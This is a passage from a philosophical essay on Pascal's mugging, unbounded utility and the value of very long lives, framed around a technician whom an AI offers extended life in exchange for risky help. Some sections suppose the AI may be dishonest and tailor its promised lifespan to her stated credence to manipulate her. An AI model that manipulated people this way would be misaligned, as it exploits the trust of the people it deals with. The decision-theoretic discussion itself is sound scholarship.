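
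- the agent gives a positive probability to every rule that a computer could follow and that fits the results so far;
- a computer could calculate, from the program for any such rule, a positive number that the rule's probability is never below;
- the agent's utility depends on the output, and its size has no limit and stays above some computable function that also has no limit.

The expected utility of any untried action is then a sum that never settles on a value.

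To prove this, de Blanc lists all possible programs and takes the largest output that the first n give for the action in question. As n increases, this maximum repeatedly exceeds any function a computer could calculate. The probabilities can't shrink that fast, because a computable function sets a minimum for them. Infinitely many rules therefore have a utility whose size is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each of these adds or subtracts at least 1, so the sum can't converge. If a computer can calculate the utility function, the sums converge only when the function is bounded.

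De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. He suggests several ways to avoid it, such as having the agent consider fewer hypotheses or care about something other than its own perceptions, and thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

The theorem is a problem for the mugger's argument as well as for his victim. A utility function that values every year of life equally is unbounded and computable. If the technician's beliefs fit the theorem's other assumptions, the expected value of refusing is undefined too, and she can't compare 40 years with 46. Expected-value reasoning would then give her no reason to accept the offer or to do anything else.

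However, her beliefs need not fit the assumptions. If her credences shrink fast enough for the sums to converge, they violate the second assumption. De Blanc has shown that a preference for simple hypotheses won't produce such credences, but not that they would be unreasonable.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty that depends directly on the size of the payoff, which *Pascal's Muggle* calls a leverage penalty. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, someone who doesn't yet know which of them she is should give herself about a 1 in N chance of being the one who chooses. So if a stranger claims that N lives depend on her, she should start with a credence of roughly 1 in N. This gives a = 1, and the argument doesn't rely on wanting to avoid paying the mugger.

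The leverage penalty isn't quite enough by itself. A 1 in N chance of saving N lives is worth one life whatever N is, and adding up that one life for every possible N gives infinity again. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity penalty, which he thinks should make the sum converge.

But the technician's AI is offering a long life to one person, the technician herself, who is also the one choosing. She isn't being offered power over N people, so a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply. For most of Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger's offer also benefits only Pascal. The mugger finally mentions all the orphans who will benefit if Pascal hands over the wallet, which on Hanson's reasoning should make the offer harder to believe.

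Counting moments of life might bring the penalty back. Yudkowsky suggests replacing people with points in a network of causes and effects, and each year of a life could be such a point. If the AI breaks its promise and the technician lives to 80, a randomly chosen year of her life has a 1 in 80 chance of being the current one. If she lives another million years, the chance is about 1 in a million. Finding herself in this year would therefore be evidence for the shorter life, and would reduce her odds on the promise by a factor of about 12,500. Even on the generous numbers, her credence would fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2.5 million, and she should refuse.

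I doubt that this version works, to judge by what it implies elsewhere.

A ten-year-old who reasoned this way would think she was more likely to die young than her health suggests, simply because she is ten. Life tables easily outweigh this effect for her, but there are no such tables for people who have been offered indefinite life.

The comparison with Hanson's argument also fails. Power over the fates of N strangers is rare because few people can have it at once, but power over one's own later years is common. In a million-year life, a fatal mistake in any of the first 500,000 years would forfeit at least 500,000 more, so half the years in such a life have at least that much at stake. Hanson's argument would therefore protect the technician better against an AI that promised to save a million strangers than against one that promised her a million years.

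### Correcting for rough estimates

Another reason to distrust large promises is that large estimates are often mistaken. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a restaurant whose 3 reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second. Three reviews are weak evidence, so a diner should expect the first restaurant to be only slightly better than average.

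Karnofsky's formula takes a weighted average of an estimate and what the person expected beforehand. It gives each a weight of 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation (its typical error). Suppose she expected an effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and then receives an estimate of X so rough that its standard deviation is also X. Her expectation gets a weight of 1 and the estimate gets a weight of 1/X², so the average is X/(X² + 1).

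For the technician, let one unit be ten years, assuming that few of her decisions change her lifespan by more than that. An estimate that a choice will add 10 years, give or take 10, is then worth 5 years to her. An estimate of 100 years, give or take 100, is worth about one year. The AI's promise of a million years, give or take a million, is worth 53 minutes. Each tenfold increase in a large promise makes it about a tenth as valuable, as in the a = 2 column of the table.

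This result depends on the bell curve that Karnofsky uses for prior expectations. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that people should adjust rough estimates but says that this kind of curve is wrong for the mugger. On the technician's curve, a gain of 1,000 years is 100 standard deviations from the middle, so its probability is less than 1 in 10^2,000. She has learned nothing about ageing that could justify such confidence. With a curve that thins out more slowly, the answer would again depend on how slowly, so the formula assumes a steep fall in credence without justifying it.

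The person receiving the AI's offer will get either a million years or nothing, and her doubt is about which, so the offer also isn't much like a rough measurement. Karnofsky says he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than his formal framework. His broader advice, to prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones, doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

Russell's Arnauld suggests that Pascal should correct his credence for his own mistakes instead. In one example, half of muggers have a 1 in 10^16 chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10^20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. He should halve his guess when it is the higher figure and multiply it by about 5,000 when it is the lower. He then plans to refuse some muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. More importantly, neither correction depends on the size of the promise, so a mugger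 can offset a halved credence by doubling his offer.

### What the offer itself reveals

Bostrom's mugger says that his claim to have magical powers must be at least slight evidence that he has them. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone without such powers would be to make the same claim. When the technician hears the AI's offer, she should multiply her odds that it will deliver by the chance that an honest AI would make such an offer, divided by the chance that a dishonest one would. Either AI would need her help and know that people want to live, so the two chances are probably similar. If they are 90% for an honest AI and 80% for a dishonest one, a credence of 1 in 100 million rises to about 1 in 89 million.

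The exact number in the offer may be more informative, because a dishonest AI can choose whatever number will persuade her, while an honest one can promise only what it expects to deliver. Suppose she tells the AI that her credence is 1 in 7,301,942, and it promises 29,207,765 years, one more than she needs to break even. An honest AI would hardly ever promise that figure by chance, so she could be nearly certain that the AI had worked backwards from her answer.

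Suppose 1 in 10 honest AIs would promise a listener a billion years of life or more, compared with 9 in 10 dishonest ones that knew how she reasoned. Hearing such a promise would then cut her odds that the AI was honest by a factor of nine. But a billion years is a thousand times as long as a million, so the larger promise would still be much more tempting. Her suspicion would offset the larger promises only if honest offers became rarer, relative to dishonest ones, as fast as the promises grew. If she were known to be willing to accept, she would attract more dishonest offers, but not necessarily at that rate.

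### Disbelieving good evidence

A person who discounts high-stakes claims heavily enough to ignore every mugger may also reject true ones. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the listener replies that the probability is about one in a googolplex. The mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky. The listener is impressed but still refuses, because whatever a human brain could experience, it would always be more likely that his neurons had misfired than that the mugger was telling the truth. A few days later, a physicist shows him simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He rejects them too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

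For the lifespans an AI might actually provide, evidence can overcome a penalty of 1 in N much more easily. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a million-to-one claim needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, and a claim at 1 in 10^15 needs about 50. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who watches 100 coin flips comes to believe in a sequence that had a probability of 1 in 2^100. The technician could be convinced of a 10^15-year life in principle, but the evidence would have to concern the AI's honesty as well as its abilities, whereas a fiery portal is evidence only of the mugger's power.

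The bell curve does much worse. It gives a probability of less than 1 in 10^2,000, so the technician would have to disbelieve in a cure for ageing even if hospitals were offering it and she had met patients who were 300 years old.

Yudkowsky would handle extreme surprises by reconsidering the penalty. If he had given something a probability of 1 in 10^100 and then saw strong evidence for it, he would conclude that he had probably misjudged the original probability. He admits that this isn't strictly coherent, but thinks it reasonable for a mind that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs. The mugger would have to actually show him the portal, though, because asking him to imagine it wouldn't have the same effect. Yudkowsky still considered the problem wide open.

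If the technician is open to evidence, weak evidence can persuade her to risk her life on a tiny chance. In the a = 1 column of the table, her expected gain is 1 year for every promise, and she needs more than 4. Evidence five times as likely from an honest AI as from a dishonest one would raise the gain to about 5 years. A plausible explanation of why the AI cares about her might be enough. If the promise were 10^15 years, she would then be risking her life on a chance of 5 in 10^15.

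The online essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger is to give large payoffs a low prior probability. Recklessness is the view that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one. The essay concedes that someone whose credence falls as the payoff grows might still take some long-shot gambles. The technician could be one of these people even if her credence fell exactly in proportion to the promise.

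## How a series of good trades ends in near-certain death

So far, the technician's best reason for refusing has been that she distrusts the AI. Suppose the AI has now shown that it never lies and can do everything it claims. It tells her the exact odds of each deal, so she can no longer refuse larger promises on the grounds that they are less credible. She can still accept a series of trades that each look excellent and end up with a deal that will almost certainly kill her.

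### The Lifespan Dilemma

The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that anyone who puts no upper limit on the value of a lifespan has to accept trading an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky broke this kind of trade into small steps.

A customer starts with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, a salesman offers to replace her lifespan of L years with one of 10^L years, but her chance of survival would fall by one part in a million, from 80% to 79.99992%. He then keeps offering her the same trade for free.

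After n trades, her chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999^n. This reaches 1 in 10^1000 when

n = ln(0.8 × 10^1000) / −ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798,

or after about 2.3 billion trades. Her original lifespan was a tower of three tens, and each trade adds another ten. Yudkowsky gives the final height as 2,302,360,800. If she doesn't get this lifespan, she dies within the hour.

Caring less about later years won't necessarily save her. Suppose she values only the logarithm of her lifespan, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same amount. The first trade still raises that logarithm from ten billion to 10^10,000,000,000. If she valued only the number of tens in the tower, she would stop at about a million tens, where one more adds too little to make up for the risk, and she would still have a 29% chance of survival. But Yudkowsky's salesman can also offer to replace a tower of ten tens with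 a tower whose height is the value of the first, in exchange for one part in ten billion of her chance of survival. As long as her utility function is unbounded, he can always offer lifespans that grow fast enough to tempt her.

Once she sees that the trades have left her almost certain to die, she regrets them, and the salesman offers to restore her original 80% chance for a second penny. She pays and is back where she started, with two cents less.

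### Tickets from the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story with smaller numbers. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new tickets, each for ten times as many years as the one before, at 0.999 times the probability. An hour later you have made 50,000 trades, your ticket has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

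| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so an expected-value reasoner who values all years equally accepts every trade. Most other people would surely accept the first few. If an honest AI offered the technician a series of treatments on these terms, five would turn her 40 years into 4 million, with only a 0.5% total risk of death.

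The problem can also arise without a cunning opponent. In the online discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one defender of recklessness suggests that an expected-value reasoner could avoid being mugged with a richer decision rule for cases where someone is acting strategically against her, but calls this speculation and proposes no specific rule. Even if such a rule exists, it would not help a patient whose doctors had discovered a series of treatments with the same odds as the devil's tickets.

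### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that everyone who compares risky options has to accept at least one of three unattractive views:

- **Recklessness:** a large enough finite prize is worth any sure good, however small the chance of winning it.
- **Timidity:** a slight fall in the probability of a good sometimes can't be made up by any finite increase in its size, however strictly we define "slight".
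- **Non-transitivity:** one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Suppose someone who rejects timidity and non-transitivity is offered a choice between 100 years of life for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much longer life.

1. Because she isn't timid, she thinks a large enough gain can always make up for some sufficiently small cut in probability. Suppose that a cut of 0.1% is small enough.
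2. There is then some lifespan that she would rather have with probability 0.999 than have 100 years for certain.
3. There is also a longer lifespan that she would rather have with probability 0.999², an even longer one with probability 0.999³, and so on.
4. After 27,618 cuts, the probability is below one in a trillion. The last cut can be slightly smaller, to make it exactly one in a trillion.
5. She prefers each deal to the one before, so by transitivity she prefers the last deal to the 100 certain years.

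The same steps work for any starting lifespan and any final probability, so she is reckless. The cuts can vary in proportion. Beckstead and Thomas assume only that every probability has some range around it that counts as close, so the probability can't get stuck just above some threshold as the cuts get smaller.

The proof never mentions expected value. Someone who answers the mugger by rejecting expected-value reasoning therefore still has to choose among these three views.

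Ordinary caution isn't enough to avoid recklessness. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give a good outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. A one in a million chance then counts as one in a trillion, but the offerer can make up for this by making the prize a million times as valuable. With squared probabilities, each of the devil's trades multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98 instead of 9.99.

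Non-transitivity lets the technician approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. Beckstead and Thomas leave a full discussion of it to others, but Yudkowsky's salesman illustrates one problem, which is that a customer with these preferences will pay to start the trades and pay again to undo them. Non-transitivity is also hard to justify when only years of life are at stake. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, observes that the most compelling arguments for it assume more than one kind of value.

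### What recklessness costs

A reckless person can prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 years of life if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one year to the expected winnings, since half of 2 is 1, a quarter of 4 is 1, and so on, so the expected number of years is infinite.

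Suppose the technician values all years equally and has just won about a trillion years in this game. She would give them all back to play again, although she would then have a 50% chance of winning only two years. She would do the same whatever she had won. For her, an unplayed game is therefore better than every possible result of the game she has just played, even though the two games were identical before she began. Beckstead and Thomas find it compelling that one option is better than another if it is better than everything the other could lead to. Her preference violates this principle.

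Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless person faces this problem, whether or not she reasons by expected value. For any lifespan, recklessness implies that there is a second lifespan such that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is also a third such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. Suppose one game offers a half chance of the second lifespan, a quarter chance of the third, and so on. The game is at least as good as any one of these chances alone, so it is better than the certainty of any lifespan it could give. To avoid this conclusion, the reckless person would have to deny that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good, which seems even harder to deny. None of the timid views they consider has this problem.

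The technician may end up reckless even if she is unsure whether she should be. Suppose she is 99% confident that the value of added life has a ceiling and 1% confident that it doesn't. If she handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, her overall utility function is a weighted sum of a bounded function and an unbounded one. The sum is unbounded, so she is reckless. She could avoid this by acting on the theory she finds most likely, but she would then have to handle uncertainty about value differently from uncertainty about facts.

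### Any chance of endless life

Recklessness about very long lives leads to an obsession with endless ones. A reckless person would trade any finite life for a tiny chance of some much longer one. An endless life is better still, so she would also make the trade for the same tiny chance of that. Someone offering her a longer finite life has to promise more years as the odds get worse, but she would accept any chance of an endless life, however small.

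Beckstead and Thomas extend this to choices where both options carry some chance of endless life. Suppose the first option gives a slightly higher chance of endless life but nothing if it fails, while the second gives a long finite life if it fails. In the cases where both lead to endless life, they are equally good. In the remaining cases, only the first has any chance of endless life, so a reckless person prefers it. She cares only about which option is more likely to make her live forever.

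This lets the technician compare two options whose expected lifespans are both infinite. In the standard case, she faces a 10% risk of immediate death if the AI breaks its promise. If she has a 1 in a million chance of living forever even without its help, accepting reduces that chance by about a tenth. She should therefore accept if she thinks the AI has more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of making her live forever. The 40 years she already expects no longer affect the decision.

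Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a reckless person would have to keep looking for such tiny differences in everything she did, since it would be suspiciously convenient if they always cancelled out exactly. Beckstead and Thomas think the practical effects might be milder. A healthy, flourishing civilisation is probably more likely to discover how to produce infinite value, if anyone can, so people might pursue much the same goals as before, but for odd reasons. The main reason not to smoke would be that it lowers your chance of surviving until someone discovers how to make you live forever, and the suffering of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. A far-future society that was almost certain endless life was impossible might still spend nearly everything searching for it instead of building a utopia.

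Ruling out infinite lives wouldn't end the obsession, because a reckless person is likely to want any chance of playing a St Petersburg game just as badly, and every prize in that game is finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also notes that the problem arises in finite cases, and tentatively suggests that the solution lies in limits on how demanding morality can be. Such limits might excuse people from sacrificing themselves for a tiny chance of helping others enormously, but they don't help the technician, who wants to know which choice is better for her.

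### The defence of recklessness

Wilkinson accepts that recklessness is counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

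In one of his arguments, Wilkinson considers how someone who isn't reckless would treat smaller stakes. Suppose the technician would not exchange 40 certain years for a one in a trillion chance of any finite lifespan, however long. She might still exchange one certain second for that chance of a long enough life. But 40 years is about 1.3 billion seconds, so she would reverse her choice if both lifespans were multiplied by 1.3 billion, even though their ratio stayed the same. If she wouldn't give up even the briefest moment, then there are two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no lifespan at the lower probability is better than a moment at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

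The argument is stronger for moral value than for years of life. Wilkinson has in mind a view on which each additional happy life adds the same amount of value, so multiplying all the outcomes by the same number should not change which option is better. He allows that scale can matter for money or apples, where the hundredth may be worth less than the first. The technician could reasonably think that additional years of life also become less valuable.

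Wilkinson makes a more important concession in discussing the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that one short life has too few bets in it for long-run averages to matter. He answers that many people make moral choices, so long shots can succeed across the group. But he grants that for choices about one's own life, the objection seems, on the face of it, a good reason to reject reckless conclusions. Survival offers are choices of this kind, so one of the leading defences of recklessness gives the technician little reason to accept one. Still, she can't work out from the objection which of the devil's trades to refuse.

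Two further arguments for recklessness involve people and events that nobody can now affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare a tiny chance of creating some happy lives with a chance a trillion times higher of creating a trillion times as many. The second seems obviously better, but a timid person may have to deny this because of what might be happening in a distant galaxy. Wilkinson argues that someone who rejects recklessness may have to prefer a long shot while she doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, even though she would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists discovered.

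In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that the general principles behind these two arguments also count against recklessness. The galaxy argument relies on the idea that distant events beyond our influence shouldn't affect which option is better here. Russell imagines a St Petersburg lottery, W, that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two other lotteries, X and Y, have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case. W is better than either, so W here and the same W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there.

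But suppose an extra coin toss links X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W that depend on the same tosses also create exactly twice as many lives as W, so the principle implies that a result is better than itself.

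Wilkinson's argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that you shouldn't prefer an option now if you would stop preferring it no matter what you learned. A reckless person breaks this rule when she prefers a slightly improved St Petersburg game to a separate ordinary one. Whatever she learned the improved game had paid, she would then prefer the unplayed ordinary game.

Russell finds that narrower versions of both principles do support recklessness, at least for gains or for losses, but it is hard to justify the narrow versions without also supporting the general ones. He leaves the question open. His objections weaken some of the reasons for thinking timidity is the worse choice, but they don't affect the proof that anyone with transitive preferences must be reckless or timid, which he accepts.

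### Which trade to refuse

If the devil had offered only the last ticket, the technician could have refused it as too unlikely to work. If she gives that answer after the chain of trades, and her preferences are transitive, she must also say that some ticket was no worse than another with ten times as many years and a chance of working only 0.1% lower.

Beckstead and Thomas make this harder by dividing a single trade into smaller ones. In a version of their example adapted to years of life, she has a 10% chance of winning 1,000 years. Someone offers to make the prize ten times larger, except that in 1% of the cases where she wins, she gets 999 years instead. She would surely accept, since if she wins she will probably gain 9,000 years and can lose at most one. The next offer again multiplies the main prize by ten and takes another year from the prize in those same unlucky cases. After 1,000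 such offers, she has a 9.9% chance of a vast lifespan and gets nothing in the unlucky cases. To refuse the whole trade, she would have to refuse one of these smaller ones.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested refusing some trade arbitrarily, arguing that human motives were never consistent enough to follow to their logical conclusion. This is sensible practical advice, since the technician could stop after 100 of the devil's trades with a 90% chance of living 10^100 years, and nobody would think she had done badly. But if she always maximized expected value, she couldn't stop there, because the next ticket would always have a higher expected value. If the devil never ran out of tickets, she would trade forever and never use one.

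Another possibility is that some of the tickets can't be ranked against each other. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that people who dislike recklessness should adopt incomplete preferences, which neither favour the long shot nor rule it out. The technician could then stop without making a mistake, but trading all the way to near-certain death wouldn't be a mistake either. This still counts as timidity under Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that the smaller, likelier good not be worse than the long shot.

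In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that someone who wants a rule that tells her to stop seems to need either a bounded utility function or a theory other than expected utility. The two can stop her at very different points. If she valued N years at N/(N + 1 million), so that no lifespan could be worth more than 1, she would refuse the devil's tenth trade and keep a 99% chance of a billion years. If she instead valued all years equally but treated any probability below one in a million as zero, she would refuse the 13,809th trade, when she was already almost certain to die that night.

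## Whether the value of more life has a ceiling

The technician could refuse the devil's tenth ticket if the value of a life had a low enough ceiling, but wanting to refuse is a poor reason to believe that such a ceiling exists. She also needs the right kind of limit, because most ordinary ways that extra years might matter less would not give her grounds to refuse.

### Diminishing value and bounded value

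Many people would agree that the thousandth extra year of life is worth less than the first. The argument's third premise is consistent with this, as long as the total value of the extra years keeps rising without limit.

Compare two ways of valuing T further years of life:

- logarithmic: u(T) = ln(1 + T/100)
- bounded: u(T) = 1 − exp(−T/100)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The two functions give almost the same value to the next few years, and both flatten within a century or so. On the logarithmic function, each tenfold increase in an already long life adds another 2.3, so the total has no upper limit. The bounded function never reaches 1. It gives forty years a value of 0.33, a century 0.63 and three centuries 0.95, so everything after the first three centuries can add at most 0.05.

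In the standard case, the bounded function gives refusing a value of 0.330. If the technician accepts and the AI breaks its promise, she has a 90% chance of her 40 years, worth 0.297. If the AI keeps its promise, she gets almost 1, however long the promised life. The break-even credence for a very long life is therefore given by

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.297 = 0.330,

so that p is about 4.7%. Raising the promise can't push it any lower.

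| Further years promised (N) | All years equal | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 0.0004% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 10^15 | 4 in 10^15 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 10^14,615 | 4 in 10^14,615 | 1 in a million | 4.7% |

With the bounded function, she would refuse an offer of a million years even under the generous assumptions, which include a 1 in 200 chance that the AI delivers.

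The logarithmic function protects her fairly well even though it has no ceiling. For any life that backups could plausibly provide, she would need a credence of at least about 1 in 1,000 to accept, so the offer is an ordinary gamble. The AI would have to promise 10^14,615 years before she would act on a chance of one in a million. A long enough promise would still persuade her if her credence stayed fixed. But if her credence falls as the promise grows, it can protect her while falling much more slowly than it would need to if all years counted equally, because any fixed positive power of N eventually outgrows the logarithm of N.

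A ceiling can also be too high to help. In the online discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant objects that bounds are arbitrary and that a mugging still works if they are wide enough. If the technician's function had 1,000 in place of 100, the lowest break-even credence would be 0.4%, and with a million it would be 4 in a million. To rely on a ceiling, she needs a reason to think that the value of her life levels off within centuries.

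### Williams and the tedium of immortality

The best-known reason to think the value of more life has a ceiling comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *The Makropulos case* (Williams, 1973) discusses a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that keeps her at one age for 300 years. By then she finds her life so dull that she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone would eventually find life that dull.

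In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman (2020) reconstruct Williams's argument as follows. Some desires, such as the desire for water, matter to a person only because she is alive. Others, which Williams called categorical desires, give her a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up. Given enough time, she will satisfy each categorical desire or lose interest in it. She will then either become intolerably bored or acquire new desires very unlike her old ones. In both cases, she has no reason now to want to live past that point.

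If this is right, and the technician can end her life when she chooses, the value of a longer life eventually stops growing. Suppose she would run out of reasons to live in 300 years and values every year equally until then. No promise could be worth more than 260 further years to her, and her break-even credence would never fall below 1.5%. If she couldn't end her life, the later years might count against the offer.

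John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reply that some desires are inexhaustible. Someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because people keep writing new ones. Other philosophers give the pursuit of justice or self-improvement as examples. Shelly Kagan answers that such projects can lose their appeal without ending. A visitor to the galaxy's museums, for example, may find that nothing new engages him after he has seen billions of great paintings.

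An endless life might always be worth continuing, but its total value could still have a ceiling. Suppose someone reads novels forever, and each gives 99% as much pleasure as the one before. There would always be a reason to read another, but all of them together would be worth only 100 times the first. The total can grow without limit only if later pleasures don't shrink so quickly.

Two other replies could support the idea that the value of more life has no ceiling. Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times, such as climbing Everest, from those they can enjoy repeatedly if they space them out, such as a favourite song. Christopher Belshaw adds that people forget, so a twentieth viewing of *Hamlet* would bore only someone who remembered the other nineteen. If each century can be as enjoyable as the last, the total keeps growing. Roy Perrett finds a life of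 endless forgotten repetition nauseating and objects that it would be meaningless, but a person might reasonably care more about enjoying it.

The technician might also change enough to find new things to do. A mind with a quadrillion bits of memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself unless it grows. The salesman in *The Lifespan Dilemma* promises his customer as much memory as she needs, and argues that an exponentially longer life would let her explore every possible mind of her present size. Williams would presumably ask whether the enlarged mind was still hers in any way she now cares about.

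His argument also seems to apply to children, as David Benatar points out. A small child may have none of the desires she will have as an adult, and might not understand her future career, but she has good reason to grow up. If she can benefit from a life she doesn't yet understand, perhaps someone facing a fourth century of life can too.

Gorman defends a weaker conclusion, that some people might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. To enjoy it, a person would need a desire that never runs out, and would have to avoid finding it futile to resume projects she had forgotten. She could hardly learn whether she meets either condition without living far longer than people do now. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing immortality is also a risk, because she might miss an enormous good. For an expected-value reasoner, their argument is stronger than Gorman's.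 If the technician thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is suited to endless life, the AI can offset her doubt by promising 1,000 times as many years, provided that she can leave if she turns out to be unsuited to it.

### Caring less about distant years

A ceiling could exist even if every later year were as happy as this one, because the technician might have less reason now to care about the person who would live those years. Jeff McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with five years to live. A cure would give him about 60 happy years but change his personality completely, so that he would hate his favourite sports and lose his closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Ben Bradley thinks this reaction is a mistake, and that a change of character is irrelevant to self-interest as long as the same person survives.

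Derek Parfit argued that personal identity comes in degrees, so that a young person is less the same person as her 80-year-old self than as her 40-year-old self. The online essay *Is death bad?* replies that this gives no clear reason to worry less about death, and may only be a reason to worry more about ageing. But the technician is deciding how much to risk for very distant years, and Parfit's view makes those years worth less to her. Suppose her concern falls by 1% for each year of distance. Her concern for all her future years then adds up to about 100 years' worth, and as years are added the total follows the bounded function almost exactly.

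Sophie-Grace Chappell thinks a gradual change is less troubling than McMahan's cure because a person's projects overlap like the threads of a rope. Marya Schechtman answers that a person can also lose her identity slowly. The overlapping projects explain why each century's technician would want to live into the next, but they are weaker grounds for thinking that today's technician should risk her life for a successor a million years away.

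Discounting the future at a steady rate also puts a ceiling on the value of more life. At 1% a year, a year of life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/22,000 as much as the next one. A rate that falls over time may not produce a ceiling. For example, if a year of life t years from now has a weight of 100/(100 + t), it counts for half as much after 100 years and a tenth as much after 900, and the total grows logarithmically, with no ceiling.

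It is also unclear why the technician should care less about a year merely because it is later. She may not live to see it, but her credence in the promise already accounts for that risk, so discounting later years for it would count the risk twice and make the offer look worse than it is. The same applies to her doubt about whether an uploaded copy would be her, if her credence already includes it.

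### A coin flip for immortality

A thought experiment on the economics blog EconLog provides some evidence about what people value. Caplan (2018) imagined a fair coin that gives healthy immortality on heads and instant death on tails. He noted that the expected value of flipping the coin seems infinite, but suspected that almost nobody would do it, and said that he shuddered at the idea himself.

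His readers disagreed. One, aged 25, would take the flip fairly easily. Another compared it to transplant surgery, which people with failing organs fear but desperately seek. Those who refused said they feared sudden death, gave less weight to distant years, or doubted that the prize would be good. The doubters imagined outliving everyone they loved, or being unable to die in a ruined world. Such doubts explain a refusal even if the value of a good life has no ceiling.

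The economist David Henderson said he would flip at 90, or perhaps 85. If the offer stays open, almost anyone should wait. The technician, for example, could flip near the end of her natural life, which would let her keep most of her 40 years and still have her chance at the prize. The 25-year-old also said that she would delay if she could. Henderson's answer therefore doesn't show that he gives little value to a very long life. The offer would have to be take-it-or-leave-it to test how much people value the extra years.

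Suppose the technician gets such an offer, has no doubts about the prize, and still refuses. Refusing one particular lifespan doesn't necessarily show that the value of more life has a ceiling for her. If each added year is worth much less to her than the last, she might turn down 1,000 years and accept a million. But if she is an expected-value reasoner and would refuse *any* lifespan at even odds, no life can be worth more to her than twice her remaining 40 years. Under the bounded function above, she would accept a long enough lifespan, because the flip would be worth almost 0.5 and her 40 years are worth 0.33. If she discounted her future at 2% a year instead of 1%, she would refuse any lifespan.

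Caution could also account for her answer. On Buchak's theory, the technician might square the chance of winning, so that one half counts as a quarter. The flip is then worth 0.25 on the bounded function, and she should keep her 40 years. But on the logarithmic function, she should still flip for anything over 284 years. Such caution can therefore make a moderate ceiling more effective, but can't replace one.

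Ordinary expected utility theory instead treats risk aversion as a flattening of the utility function. Beckstead and Thomas explain that a person might think extra years add value without limit and still have a bounded utility function, because she is extremely averse to risk. She would choose the same gambles as someone for whom the value of life had a ceiling.

A single coin flip is a poor test of whether the value of more life has a ceiling. *Is death bad?* suggests asking people whether they would prefer 25 healthy years for certain or a gamble with equal chances of 60 years and imminent death, but warns that risk aversion might bias their answers. It would be more revealing to ask someone the lowest chance of 1,000 more years for which she would give up her remaining years, then ask the same about a million years and a billion. If her answers stopped falling as the number of years grew,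 that would suggest a ceiling on the value she places on more life.

### What a ceiling costs

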